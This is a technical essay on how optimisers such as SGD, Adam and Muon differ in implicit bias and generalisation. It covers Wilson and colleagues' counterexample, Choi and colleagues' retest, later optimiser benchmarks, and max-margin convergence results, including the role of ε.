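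Only one perfect fit has this form, and it has the smallest l2 norm of all perfect fits. To see this, let w = Xᵀα be a perfect fit in the span and let v be any other perfect fit. Both give the same outputs on the training set, so X(v − w) = 0, and therefore

w·(v − w) = α·X(v − w) = 0

The difference between the two fits is at right angles to w, so by Pythagoras' theorem

‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v − w‖²

which is larger than ‖w‖² whenever v differs from w.

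This is why gradient descent, SGD, momentum and the conjugate gradient method all end at the same solution, as long as they converge to a perfect fit.

### Where adaptive methods end instead

Adaptive methods leave the span because they divide each coordinate of the gradient by a different number. In general nobody has a simple formula for their end point, but Wilson and colleagues found a special case that has one. Let u = Xᵀy, and suppose that some number c satisfies

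X sign(u) = c·y

A model with weights sign(u) therefore outputs c on every positive training example and −c on every negative one. Their lemma is that, under this condition, AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam all converge to sign(u)/c when started at zero.

Entry j of u is the sum of feature j over the positive examples minus its sum over the negative ones, so its sign indicates which class the feature goes with overall. The sign solution gives all features with a non-zero entry in u weights of the same size, whether they go with the label in every example or in only one.

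The proof is by induction. Suppose that all the weights so far have been multiples of sign(u), which is true at the start because zero is such a multiple. If w = λ sign(u), then Xw = λc·y, so the gradient is

Xᵀ(λc·y − y) = (λc − 1)u

All gradients so far are then multiples of the same vector u. Their running average is also a multiple of u, and the square root of the running average of their squares is a multiple of |u|, the vector of absolute values. Dividing the first by the second, coordinate by coordinate, gives a multiple of sign(u). The next weights are therefore also a multiple of sign(u), and the same holds at every later step. Where an entry of u is zero, the gradient is always zero and the weight never moves. The only multiple of sign(u) that fits the data is the one with λ = 1/c.

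The sign solution also has the smallest l-infinity norm of all perfect fits, as in the two-weight example. With n training examples, every perfect fit satisfies u·w = y·Xw = n. Since u·w is at most ‖u‖₁ times the largest absolute weight, that weight must be at least n/‖u‖₁. Taking the dot product of y with both sides of the lemma's condition gives ‖u‖₁ = cn, so this lower bound equals 1/c. The sign solution meets the bound because all its non-zero weights have size 1/c.

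The proof has two gaps. It determines the direction of the weights but assumes that λ settles at 1/c, which may require the steps to shrink. It also omits ε, the stabilising constant. With ε in the denominator, the division no longer gives an exact multiple of sign(u) unless the non-zero entries of u all have the same size. At the usual value of 10⁻⁸, this makes little difference while the gradients are large, but it can affect the classifier that training eventually converges to. The size of ε later became central to the dispute about the experiments.

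### A data set on which adaptive methods fail

Wilson and colleagues then built a data set that meets the lemma's condition and on which the sign solution generalises badly. Each example has three kinds of feature:

- One feature equals the label, +1 or −1.
- Two features equal 1 in every example.
- The remaining features are unique to one example, where they equal 1, and are 0 everywhere else. A positive example has one unique feature and a negative example has five.

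Only the label feature helps classify new data. The constant features are the same for both classes, and a new example's unique features never appeared in training, so their weights are still zero.

In a training set with six positive and four negative examples, the entries of u are 10 for the label feature, 6 − 4 = 2 for each constant feature, and +1 or −1 for the unique features. With the weights sign(u), a positive training example scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and a negative one scores −1 + 2 − 5 = −4. The condition therefore holds with c = 4, and every weight in the adaptive solution is 0.25 or −0.25. A new positive example scores (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75. A new negative example scores (−1 + 2)/4 = 0.25, so the model classifies it as positive too.

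To find the minimum-norm solution w = Xᵀα, we solve XXᵀα = y. The entries of XXᵀ are the dot products between examples: 4 for a positive example with itself, 8 for a negative example with itself, 3 for two different examples of the same class, and 1 for two examples of opposite classes. By symmetry, α has one value a for all positive examples and another value b for all negative ones, which gives

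19a + 4b = 1

6a + 17b = −1

The solution is a = 21/299 and b = −25/299. Adding up the examples with these coefficients gives the weights in the table.

| | Minimum-norm solution | Adaptive solution |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the label feature | 0.756 | 0.25 |
| Weight on each constant feature | 0.087 | 0.25 |
| Weight on a positive example's unique feature | 0.070 | 0.25 |
| Weight on a negative example's unique features | −0.084 | −0.25 |
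| Output on a new positive example | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Output on a new negative example | −0.58 | 0.25 |

The minimum-norm solution classifies new positive and negative examples correctly. In the first step of gradient descent, the weight on the label feature moves five times as far as the weight on a constant feature, because its gradient is five times as large. Adaptive methods remove this difference, so the two constant features together outweigh the label feature on new negative examples. This error doesn't appear in training because each negative training example also has five unique features, which bring its output back down to −1.

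These figures differ from the ones that the paper's formulas give. The closed form in the paper has a positive coefficient for negative examples, but the coefficient must be negative. One equation in its appendix also has a wrong constant, which would put 15 in place of 17 above, and the resulting weights would output −1.19 on the negative training examples instead of −1. The corrected algebra makes the case for the minimum-norm solution slightly stronger. With p positive and q negative training examples, a new negative example scores

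(5p − 3q − 8pq)/(8pq + 15p + 3q + 5)

which is below zero whenever the training set contains at least one example of each class. New positive examples then score above zero as well. The paper instead asks for more than a third as many positive examples as negative ones.

The adaptive solution gets every new negative example wrong. If just over half of all examples are positive, its test error is therefore close to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, while the minimum-norm solution makes no errors. This proves that even when the data, model, loss and starting point are the same, the update rule alone can decide whether a model generalises. But the data set is contrived. The numbers of unique features, one and five, were chosen to make the lemma's condition hold, and later research found other problems on which Adam generalises better. We need experiments to find out whether ordinary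 training is closer to this example or to those problems.

### The experiments of 2017

Wilson and colleagues compared SGD, with and without momentum, against AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam on four tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images with a VGG-type convolutional network, predicting the next character in *War and Peace*, and two parsing tasks, which used different methods to work out the grammatical structure of sentences. They ran each experiment five times from random starting points.

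For each optimiser they tried at least five initial learning rates and added more when the best one was at the edge of the range. They also tuned how the learning rate fell during training. They left everything else at its default value, including the momentum coefficient, Adam's two averaging constants and ε.

On CIFAR-10, SGD reached a test error of 7.65 per cent, compared with 9.60 per cent for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.2 points for both, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. SGD also did best on the other three tasks, though sometimes by very little. RMSProp came close to it on *War and Peace*, and on one parsing task SGD's best accuracy score on held-out sentences was 91.24 out of 100, compared with 91.11 for Adam. On the other parsing task, Adam had one of the best results on the training data but the worst on held-out data.

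The researchers emphasised that adaptive methods did worse on new data even when their training loss was the same or lower. That pattern would be evidence that the methods reach different solutions, but the final CIFAR-10 result, which has received the most attention, doesn't show it. From epoch 50, the adaptive methods had lower training error and higher test error than SGD for a while, but by epoch 100 SGD was ahead on both, and it stayed ahead. Part of the final 1.95-point difference in test error may therefore be due to the adaptive methods fitting the training data less well. The second parsing task is better evidence, because Adam fitted the training data very well and still did worst on held-out sentences.

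On the first parsing task, Adam with its default learning rate and no decay had the best training score of any method, but it did clearly worse on held-out sentences than Adam with a tuned learning rate. Changing an optimiser's settings, like changing the optimiser, can therefore improve the training score while making held-out results worse.

### How Adam can imitate momentum

Choi and colleagues objected that the settings left at their defaults could change the result. Their argument starts from Adam's update, w ← w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε). If ε is much larger than √v̂ in every coordinate, the denominator is practically ε everywhere and the update becomes

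w ← w − (η/ε) m̂

This no longer rescales individual coordinates. It is SGD with momentum, with a learning rate proportional to η/ε. (Adam's m is an average of gradients and momentum's is a sum, but this only changes the learning rate by a constant factor, apart from a correction at the start that the learning-rate schedule can cancel.)

In the two-weight example, the first gradient is −(2, 1), so Adam's first step is η·(2/(2 + ε), 1/(1 + ε)). With ε = 10⁻⁸, both weights move equally far, as in sign descent. With ε = 1, the first weight moves 1.33 times as far as the second. With ε = 1,000, it moves almost exactly twice as far, as in gradient descent. The learning rate has to grow with ε. To match a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1, Adam with ε = 1,000 needs η = 100, which is 100,000 times the default.

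Choi and colleagues say that one optimiser includes another if some choice of settings brings its steps as close as you like to the other's, for any history of gradients. Momentum includes plain SGD, because a momentum coefficient of zero gives SGD exactly. Adam and RMSProp both include momentum. So Adam can't do worse than momentum if you tune all of its settings well enough, because you could always choose settings that approximate momentum. This holds for whatever measure you tune for, including error on held-out data.

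The conclusion follows logically, but it might not matter in practice, because the right settings could be so extreme or so rare that nobody would find them. Choi and colleagues therefore tested it on four main tasks: three image classification tasks of increasing size, up to ImageNet, and a language model. They gave each of six optimisers its own search ranges and tried 50 or 100 random combinations of settings. Within the error bars, no optimiser did worse than one it includes as a special case.

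The best values of ε on these four tasks spanned ten orders of magnitude. On ImageNet, the researchers got their highest accuracy, 77.1 per cent, from NAdam (a variant of Adam with a different form of momentum) with ε = 9,475, almost a trillion times the usual value. ε, which most people treat as a safeguard against division by zero, can therefore determine how adaptive the method is, and there is no good reason to expect one value to suit every task.

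### The retest on CIFAR-10

Choi and colleagues then reran the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment, first with the original code and then with their own. The table shows what they tuned in each case.

| Code | Settings tuned | Adam's ε in the final search | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Initial learning rate | Default | RMSProp and Adam worse than SGD, as in 2017 |
| Original | Initial learning rate, momentum, ε | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Nearly identical for all optimisers |
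| Their own | Learning-rate schedule | Default | Equal within error bars |
| Their own | Schedule, momentum and averaging constants, ε, penalty on large weights | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Similar for all optimisers |

The first row rules out a simple mistake in the original experiment. The other rows show that its ranking of the optimisers depended on the tuning protocol. For CIFAR-10, Wilson and colleagues had made the unusual choice of picking the settings with the lowest training loss, since the data set has no separate validation set. The retest also tried choosing by error on held-out images, which made no difference to the result.

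The second row is weaker evidence about adaptive methods than it appears. With ε at a million or more, Adam's rescaling of coordinates has practically disappeared. The final search covered values of η/ε from 0.1 to 10, the same range as the learning rates searched for SGD. The method that matched SGD's test error in this row was essentially SGD with momentum, run through Adam's code. If anything, this fits the original claim, because the search for a better Adam led to settings at which Adam stops being adaptive.

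The third row is a stronger reply because Adam kept the small ε of the 2017 experiments, and a better learning-rate schedule was enough to close the gap. The original protocol halved the learning rate every 25 epochs, while the new one lowered it linearly and tuned how long the decline lasted and how far it went. At least on this network and data set, the 1.95-point difference therefore depended on combining adaptive updates with a particular schedule, not on adaptive updates alone.

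### What equal test error leaves open

The retest shows that a well-tuned Adam can match SGD's test error, but not that the two reach the same solution. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so two networks with a test error of 7 per cent each get 700 of them wrong. They could miss the same 700 images or different ones, and if the two sets didn't overlap at all, the networks would disagree on 1,400 images. Choi and colleagues compared error rates, not individual predictions or weights. Even careful tuning of each optimiser can't settle whether the solutions are the same. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) starts from a case in which the errors on financial data stayed tied after separate tuning.

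The retest also does not refute the proof. Choi and colleagues correctly point out that the analysis of the constructed data set ignored ε. But including ε only shows that Adam reaches the sign solution when ε is very small and, like momentum, the minimum-norm solution when ε is very large. The update rule still selects the solution here, and ε controls which one Adam reaches.

The two papers partly answer different questions. The inclusion argument is about the best result Adam can reach after a sufficient search. Most people who use Adam never change ε, and many cannot do a hundred training runs. They need to know what Adam does near its default settings, so Wilson and colleagues' comparison may have been more relevant to them, as long as they used a similar learning-rate schedule.

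In my terms, "Adam" is too vague a name for a claim about generalisation.

Choi and colleagues propose counting Adam with a fixed ε and Adam with a tuned ε as two different optimisers, which would remove the contradiction between the two sets of results. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) takes a similar view. It uses the 2017 experiment as its main example of how the choice of search range can determine a conclusion, and suggests that a narrower claim, about adaptive methods with small ε, might have avoided the problem.

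### Other attempts to repeat the result

*Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates* (2020) reports an attempt to repeat all four of the 2017 experiments. Some findings held up, but the results on *War and Peace* pointed the opposite way. Changes in software and hardware since 2017 may have contributed, according to the paper. If such changes can reverse a ranking, the difference between the optimisers on that task was probably never very robust.

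In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) argued that we learn little about how Adam and SGD compare in general from finding one setting at which Adam matches SGD. They trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of learning rate and ε, and fitted a statistical model to the difference in test accuracy. SGD with momentum did better over a wide range of learning rates above about 0.001, and Adam did better below that. The learning rate explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the difference, and ε explained almost none.

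Bell and colleagues showed that ε hardly matters while it is small. This is consistent with Choi and colleagues' results, because the two groups tested ranges that barely overlap. Bell and colleagues tried values from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴, whereas the version of Adam that matched SGD in the retest had an ε of at least a million.

The learning-rate result has a problem too, because Bell and colleagues gave both optimisers the same learning rate at each point. The same rate means different things for the two, since only SGD's steps grow with the gradient. In the 2017 experiments, the best learning rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.5 for SGD and 0.0003 for Adam, more than a thousandfold difference. Any shared rate is therefore likely to be far from the best one for at least one of the optimisers. Bell and colleagues map where each optimiser wins, but they conclude more cautiously that, with a suitable learning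 rate for each, the choice of optimiser may make little difference to the final test error.

### What counts as fair tuning

Researchers who ran later benchmarks mostly agree that tuning can decide which optimiser comes first, but they define fair tuning differently. Giving every optimiser the same search range is unfair, for the reason just described. Separate ranges avoid this problem but depend on the experience of the researchers who choose them. Choi and colleagues chose theirs after preliminary searches, and admit that they can't easily quantify the effort involved.

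Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Progress Have We Made in Neural Network Training?*, included tuning time when they compared optimisers. They argued that comparing optimisers at their best settings ignores this time, while using random search overestimates it, because a person would stop a hopeless run early. They used Hyperband, a search method that stops weak runs early, and found in a small study that it resembled human tuning more closely than random search did. All seven optimisers they tested were competitive on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adaptive methods were generally better on language, graph and reinforcement learning tasks, but none of them was clearly the best.

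AlgoPerf is a benchmark that measures how quickly a training method reaches a fixed score on held-out data. One of its two sets of rules allows limited tuning for each task, and the other allows no outside tuning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of the first competition, reports that five entries beat the baseline when outside tuning was allowed, but only the winning entry was competitive when it wasn't.

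In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) repeated the test without outside tuning. Each of the 13 entries had to use a single configuration for all nine tasks, with only the batch size allowed to vary. A version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule came first. The second-place entry was nominally a newer method, but its settings made it practically identical to AdamW, so a well-chosen configuration of an old optimiser beat nearly all the new ones. The ranking also depended on the targets, as one version of Muon rose from sixth under the standard rules to first when the researchers made the targets 12 per cent easier.

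Weak baselines remain a problem in language-model research. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested claims that new optimisers were up to twice as fast as AdamW. They found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied training recipe could make AdamW itself twice as fast. They then tuned eleven optimisers one setting at a time, repeating the process until further changes brought little improvement. The largest remaining speed-up over AdamW was about 1.4 times, and it fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

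Wen and colleagues also found that settings that work well for one optimiser often don't suit another, even a similar one. Lion, an optimiser related to sign descent, did best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW, so copying AdamW's value would have put Lion at a disadvantage. Rankings also changed as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so comparing optimisers halfway through can give the wrong winner.

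Even when two optimisers get the same number of tuning trials, which one comes out ahead can depend on whether they are compared at equal training data or equal training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 configurations each for AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two image classification tasks. With the same amount of training data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. With the same training time, Muon was still ahead on images but AdamW was ahead on language, because their implementation of Muon took much longer per step.

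They also estimated the effect of trying only one of the 23 configurations, picked at random. On average, the loss over the course of training would be 13.7 per cent above the best available for Muon and 7.5 per cent above it for AdamW. With ten tries, both figures fell below 1 per cent. Muon therefore needed more tuning in this experiment, although the researchers note that the result depends on which 23 configurations they chose for each method. *OmniOpt* (2026), a review of recent benchmarks, also finds that the ranking of optimisers changes with the tuning budget, the model size, the batch size and the length of training.

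These benchmarks mainly compare speed and final loss, so they provide only indirect evidence about implicit regularisation. Wen and colleagues, who come closest to testing it, found that training loss and evaluation loss followed roughly the same relationship for every optimiser. This suggests that none of them generalised unusually well or badly for a given training loss. But their largest runs used about 193 billion tokens from a collection of roughly four trillion, so the models probably saw little text more than once. In that case, training loss already approximates performance on new text, which leaves little room for a gap between training and evaluation loss.

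Optimisers that reach a similar loss can also differ in other respects. Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, compared seven optimisers on diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise from it. They ran 50 or 100 tuning trials per optimiser on each task and retrained the best configurations with three random seeds. Other methods did measurably better than tuned AdamW on only two of the four tasks, and on one of these by less than 0.3 per cent.

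The researchers tuned all seven optimisers under the same protocol, and on the task of generating faces their losses were within 1.8 per cent of each other. Image quality varied much more. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better ones, ranged from 6.3 to 15.3. The optimiser with the lowest loss came fourth on this measure. The experiment used one model size and one batch size, and the best settings for some methods lay at the edge of the search range, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere.

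## From 2018: which classifier each update rule converges to

While the experiments with Adam and SGD remained hard to interpret, theorists asked a narrower question that has exact answers. If you train a linear classifier forever on data it can classify perfectly, which classifier does each update rule converge to?

Wilson and colleagues' proof covered squared loss, and for adaptive methods it needed specially structured data. Most classifiers are trained with the logistic loss or with cross-entropy, which extends it to more than two classes. For these losses, the results on which classifier each update rule converges to are more general.

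### Why the weights never stop growing

Let m = y(w·x), where the label y is +1 or −1, so m is positive when the model predicts the right class. The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−m)), which falls as m grows but never reaches zero.

Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector u gives every training example a positive m. From any weights, a small move along u raises every m and so lowers the loss. The gradient is therefore never zero, and no finite weights minimise the loss. Gradient descent with small enough steps still drives the gradient towards zero, and *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that it can only do this by making the weights longer and longer.

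Lengthening the weights doesn't change the predicted class, so what matters is the direction in which they grow.

### Gradient descent and the l2 margin

Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps of gradient descent

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector, in l2 norm, that gives every training example an m of at least 1. This vector points in the direction with the largest l2 margin, and it's also the solution of a classical method called the support vector machine. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. The direction of w(t) therefore converges to the direction of ŵ from any starting point.

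To see why, note that the logistic loss is very close to exp(−m) when m is large. The negative gradient is then

Σ exp(−mᵢ) yᵢxᵢ

so each training example contributes to the step with a weight of exp(−mᵢ). If one example has m = 10 and another has m = 20, the first counts about 22,000 times as much as the second. As the weights grow, the differences between the mᵢ grow too, until only the examples with the smallest m matter. These are called support vectors. Early steps become negligible next to the growing total, so the final direction is a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients (after multiplying each by its label). This property identifies ŵ. The sketch assumes that the direction converges at all, which takes up most of the full proof.

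The same formula explains why convergence is slow. If w = gŵ, the support vectors have m = g, so each step adds something proportional to exp(−g), and g grows like log t. The weights are only twice as long after a million steps as after a thousand. The training loss falls as 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the best one falls as 1/log t, so halving that gap requires squaring the number of steps.

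This matters when deciding when to stop training. If the limiting classifier gets a held-out example wrong, that example's m becomes more negative as the weights grow, so its loss rises even while the classifier improves. Soudry and colleagues saw this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent while validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

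This is only weak evidence that a growing margin improves accuracy, since the theorem doesn't cover the whole network and most of the improvement came early. By epoch 400, training error was down to 0.07 per cent and validation error to 9.1 per cent. Validation error fell only another 0.2 points over the next 3,600 epochs.

### The general rule for steepest descent

Gunasekar and colleagues extended the result to steepest descent in any norm. On separable data, with the exponential loss exp(−m) and small enough step sizes, the margin in that norm converges to its maximum wherever training starts.

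This sketch of the main idea assumes very small steps. Let L be the total loss, γ the largest possible margin in the chosen norm, and u a vector of length 1 that attains it.

- Moving along u raises every m by at least γ per unit of distance, so L falls at a rate of at least γL. Steepest descent chooses the direction in which L falls fastest, so it does at least as well. After travelling a distance s from a starting loss L₀, the loss is at most L₀ exp(−γs).
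- The worst-placed example contributes exp(−m) to this loss, so its m is at least γs − log L₀.
- The weights can't be longer than s plus their starting length.

The margin is the smallest m divided by the length of the weights, so it is at least

(γs − log L₀)/(s + ‖w₀‖)

which tends to γ as s grows. Nothing in the argument depends on which norm we use, and both the starting loss and the starting weights drop out. With squared loss, by contrast, training stops after a finite distance, so the early steps still matter.

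The two-weight example shows how long the starting point can matter in practice. Suppose we train it on the logistic loss from the weights (1, 1), with x = (2, 1) and y = 1. Gradient descent moves the weights along (2, 1), so their direction eventually converges to (2, 1). The limiting classifier puts the new input (1, −1.5) in the positive class, but the model at first puts it in the negative class. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction changes after about 5,900 steps, when the training loss is about 0.0003, so a model stopped at a loss of 0.001 would still predict the negative class.

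The bound also shows that the gap shrinks roughly as 1/s, where s is the distance travelled. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate travels only about log t in t steps, because its steps shrink with the gradient. In sign descent, the learning rate alone sets the length of each step, so if the rate falls as 1/√t, the distance grows as √t and the margin converges much faster.

AdaGrad is an exception because its final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size. It divides each coordinate of the gradient by the square root of the sum of that coordinate's past squared values. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that these sums stay finite on separable data because the gradients shrink quickly. The early gradients therefore have a lasting effect on the scaling.

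### Adam and idealised Muon

Old gradients fade from Adam's running averages but not from AdaGrad's sums. If the learning rate falls towards zero, the gradient eventually changes very little between steps relative to its size, so the averaging makes almost no difference. Without ε, Adam's update is then close to sign descent.

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam without ε converges to the largest l-infinity margin if β₁ is no larger than β₂, as in the default settings, and no coordinate of the first gradient is zero. When the learning rate falls as 1/tᵃ, Adam approaches the same limit for any a up to 1, but its speed depends on a. The gap to the largest margin shrinks at least as fast as 1/tᵃᐟ² for a below 2/3, and as 1/t¹⁻ᵃ for a between 2/3 and 1. At a = 1 the guaranteed rate is only 1/log t.

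Muon requires a model with a matrix of weights. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, studied linear classifiers with several classes, which have one row of weights per class. The margin here is based on the smallest lead of the correct class's output over any other class's output. They proved that Adam without ε maximises the margin measured by the matrix's largest absolute entry, while spectral descent (idealised Muon without momentum) maximises the margin measured by the spectral norm. The final version of the paper also covers Muon with momentum if the orthogonalisation step, which sets all singular values to one, is exact.

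On the same separable data, gradient descent, Adam and idealised Muon generally converge to different classifiers, and we know in advance what each one maximises. We can't tell from the theorems which classifier has the lowest test error. On Wilson and colleagues' constructed data set, the solution with the smallest l-infinity norm generalised poorly, but an l-infinity margin can suit other data better than an l2 margin.

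### What weight decay adds

These theorems assume that nothing stops the weights from growing. AdamW and most versions of Muon also shrink the weights at every step:

w ← w − η(u + λw)

where u is the optimiser's usual update and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Suppose that no entry of u is larger than 1 in size, as in sign descent. When a weight has size 1/λ, decay shrinks it by η, which cancels the largest possible step in the other direction. Larger weights must shrink, so every weight ends up no larger than 1/λ. For idealised Muon the same argument applies to singular values, and the spectral norm of each weight matrix ends up at 1/λ or less.

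*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes stronger results by Xie and Li (2024) for AdamW and by Chen and colleagues (2025) for Muon. In both cases, if training converges, it reaches a stationary point of the problem of minimising the training loss while keeping the relevant norm at or below 1/λ. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a best solution, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, but need not be the best solution.

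The same weight-decay setting therefore has very different effects on the two optimisers. With λ = 0.1, AdamW keeps each entry below 10 in size, and Muon keeps the spectral norm below 10. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix whose entries all equal 10 has a spectral norm of 10,000, so Muon's limit can be a thousand times stricter. (Many implementations rescale Muon's steps according to the shape of the matrix, which changes its limit by the same factor.)

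Weight decay also works differently in plain gradient descent, where it's equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 makes that penalty relatively weaker, but AdamW's limit stays at 1/λ.

With a finite limit on the weights, the classifier needn't have the largest margin. But Gunasekar and colleagues cite a 2004 result showing that if you minimise a loss such as the logistic loss under a limit on an lp norm, the direction of the solution tends to the one with the largest margin in that norm as you raise the limit. Weak decay should thus roughly preserve Adam's preference.

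Zhang and colleagues also constructed a small two-layer network for which AdamW and Muon reach perfect fits in separate regions. Any continuous path between the two regions passes through weights with a higher loss. In wide enough networks, the two optimisers' sets of solutions can overlap or be disjoint, depending on the strength of weight decay. The construction proves that such a separation is possible, but not that it's common.

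### How ε changes Adam's limit

Zhang, Zou and Cao left out ε because it changes which classifier Adam converges to. With separable data the gradients shrink towards zero, so they eventually become much smaller than any fixed ε. Adam then turns into gradient descent with momentum, as it did when Choi and colleagues made ε enormous. Here even the usual 10⁻⁸ has this effect if training lasts long enough. Wang and colleagues proved in 2021 and 2022 that versions of Adam with a fixed positive ε favour the classifier with the largest l2 margin.

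Both results are correct, and which one applies depends on how long training runs. In experiments on linear classifiers, Fan and colleagues found that Adam first approached the max-norm margin and then slowly turned towards the l2 margin.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long this takes for full-batch Adam. When the learning rate falls as 1/tᵃ, with a between 1/3 and 1, Adam's steps become similar to gradient descent's after a number of steps proportional to

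(log(1/ε))^(1/(1−a))

At this point the classifier still has nearly the largest l-infinity margin. Getting close to the largest l2 margin takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ means that reaching this point takes about four times as many steps, while getting close to the largest l2 margin takes roughly the square of the original number. If the learning rate falls as 1/t, the number of steps to reach this point grows as a power of 1/ε, and getting close to the largest l2 margin takes exponentially longer.

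The two changes are so far apart because the weights have grown to a length proportional to log(1/ε) by the time the gradients are as small as ε. Adam has to move them a comparable distance to change their direction noticeably. But its steps now shrink with the gradient, so the distance it covers grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, as it does for gradient descent.

Fan and Szepesvári tested this on eight artificial data sets with 64 examples and 128 features each. With ε = 10⁻¹¹, the steps had come to differ from gradient descent's by only about 6 per cent, yet 83 per cent of the gap in the l2 margin remained. The late change of classifier can improve or worsen test error, depending on the data.

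### Muon with its usual approximations

Practical Muon differs from the idealised version in two ways. It divides the gradient matrix G by ‖G‖ + ε, where ‖G‖ is the Frobenius norm and ε is 10⁻⁷ by default, and then applies a fixed number of Newton–Schulz steps, usually five. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that these two details together change the limit. On separable data, a linear classifier trained this way converges to the solution with the largest Frobenius margin, as it does with gradient descent.

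Their argument depends on what the Newton–Schulz polynomial does to very small numbers. In Jordan and colleagues' implementation, each step replaces a singular value s by

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

When s is tiny, the last two terms are negligible, so the step only multiplies s by 3.4445. Five steps multiply it by 3.4445⁵, or about 485. If the gradient is also much smaller than ε, dividing by ‖G‖ + ε is almost the same as dividing by ε. The whole update is then approximately

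(485/ε) G

This is a gradient descent step with a larger learning rate. Muon can no longer equalise the singular values, because it multiplies all of them by the same number.

Wu and colleagues then show that the small errors in this approximation don't change the final direction of the weights. Each error is at most a constant times ‖G‖², and the sum of ‖G‖² over training is finite, so the total error is finite. Gradient descent with suitable steps doesn't amplify such differences, so Muon's weights stay within a fixed distance of those from a gradient descent run. Both sets of weights grow without limit, so this distance doesn't affect their final direction.

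Their example uses a single training input, the feature matrix diag(2, 1), with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The output is 2W₁₁ + W₂₂, as in the two-weight example, but the weights now lie on the diagonal of a matrix instead of in a single row, so the gradient has two singular values that idealised Muon can equalise. The table shows the direction of the weights for each method when training starts at zero, scaled to give an output of 1. At this scale, a smaller norm means a larger margin.

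| Method | Scaled solution | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | diag(0.4, 0.2) | **0.447** | 0.4 |
| Idealised Muon | diag(1/3, 1/3) | 0.471 | **0.333** |
| Practical Muon while gradients are much larger than ε | diag(0.276, 0.447) | 0.526 | 0.447 |
| Practical Muon in the limit | diag(0.4, 0.2) | **0.447** | 0.4 |

In the third row, dividing by the Frobenius norm gives singular values of 0.894 and 0.447. Five steps of the polynomial turn them into 0.689 and 1.114, so the weaker channel now gets the larger step. As long as the gradients are large, practical Muon moves in a direction that maximises neither the Frobenius margin nor the spectral margin. In this example, its spectral margin is even smaller than gradient descent's.

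Wu and colleagues proved that, even with ε = 0, a method that uses a fixed number of Newton–Schulz steps can keep such an intermediate direction for ever. Removing ε is therefore not enough to restore the spectral limit.

Wu and colleagues recover the largest spectral margin by orthogonalising more accurately. They use the exponential loss and a different polynomial, 1.5s − 0.5s³, and increase the number of Newton–Schulz steps during training. Their formula gives 69 steps at the millionth update, compared with the usual five. For Jordan and colleagues' polynomial, the guarantee also requires ε to vary with the size of the gradient and a random number. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a fixed ε could work.

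The main theorem applies only to small learning rates. For the logistic loss, the learning rate can be at most 4ε/(R²u), where R is the largest Frobenius norm among the feature matrices and u is at least 485 for five steps of the standard polynomial. With ε = 10⁻⁷ and R = 1, the limit is below 10⁻⁹, far too small for normal training. This condition may be stricter than necessary. In experiments with the exponential loss, Wu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.05, more than their theorem for that loss allows, and the weights still turned towards the Frobenius solution. A larger ε made them turn earlier.

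### Whether ordinary training reaches the limit

Muon becomes similar to gradient descent only when the gradient's norm is well below ε/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with the default ε. A linear model on separable data can reach gradients this small, but language models seem very unlikely to. They can't predict every next word with certainty, and they often see little of their training text more than once, so their loss stays well above zero. Random batches also keep the gradient estimates noisy. I think the theorems about the final limit therefore have little bearing on the language model weights that people actually use.

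Zhang, Zou and Cao argue that people seldom run Adam until its gradients are as small as ε, but image classifiers may come closer to that point. Adam applies ε to each weight separately, and in a large network each entry of the gradient can be much smaller than the gradient's total length. In Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, which used SGD, the training loss fell to 0.00003. If the gradient's length were also 0.00003, spread evenly over ten million weights, each entry would be about 10⁻⁸, Adam's default ε. Long training could therefore plausibly change the form of Adam's steps, but according to Fan and Szepesvári's analysis of linear models, the classifier itself would take much longer to change.

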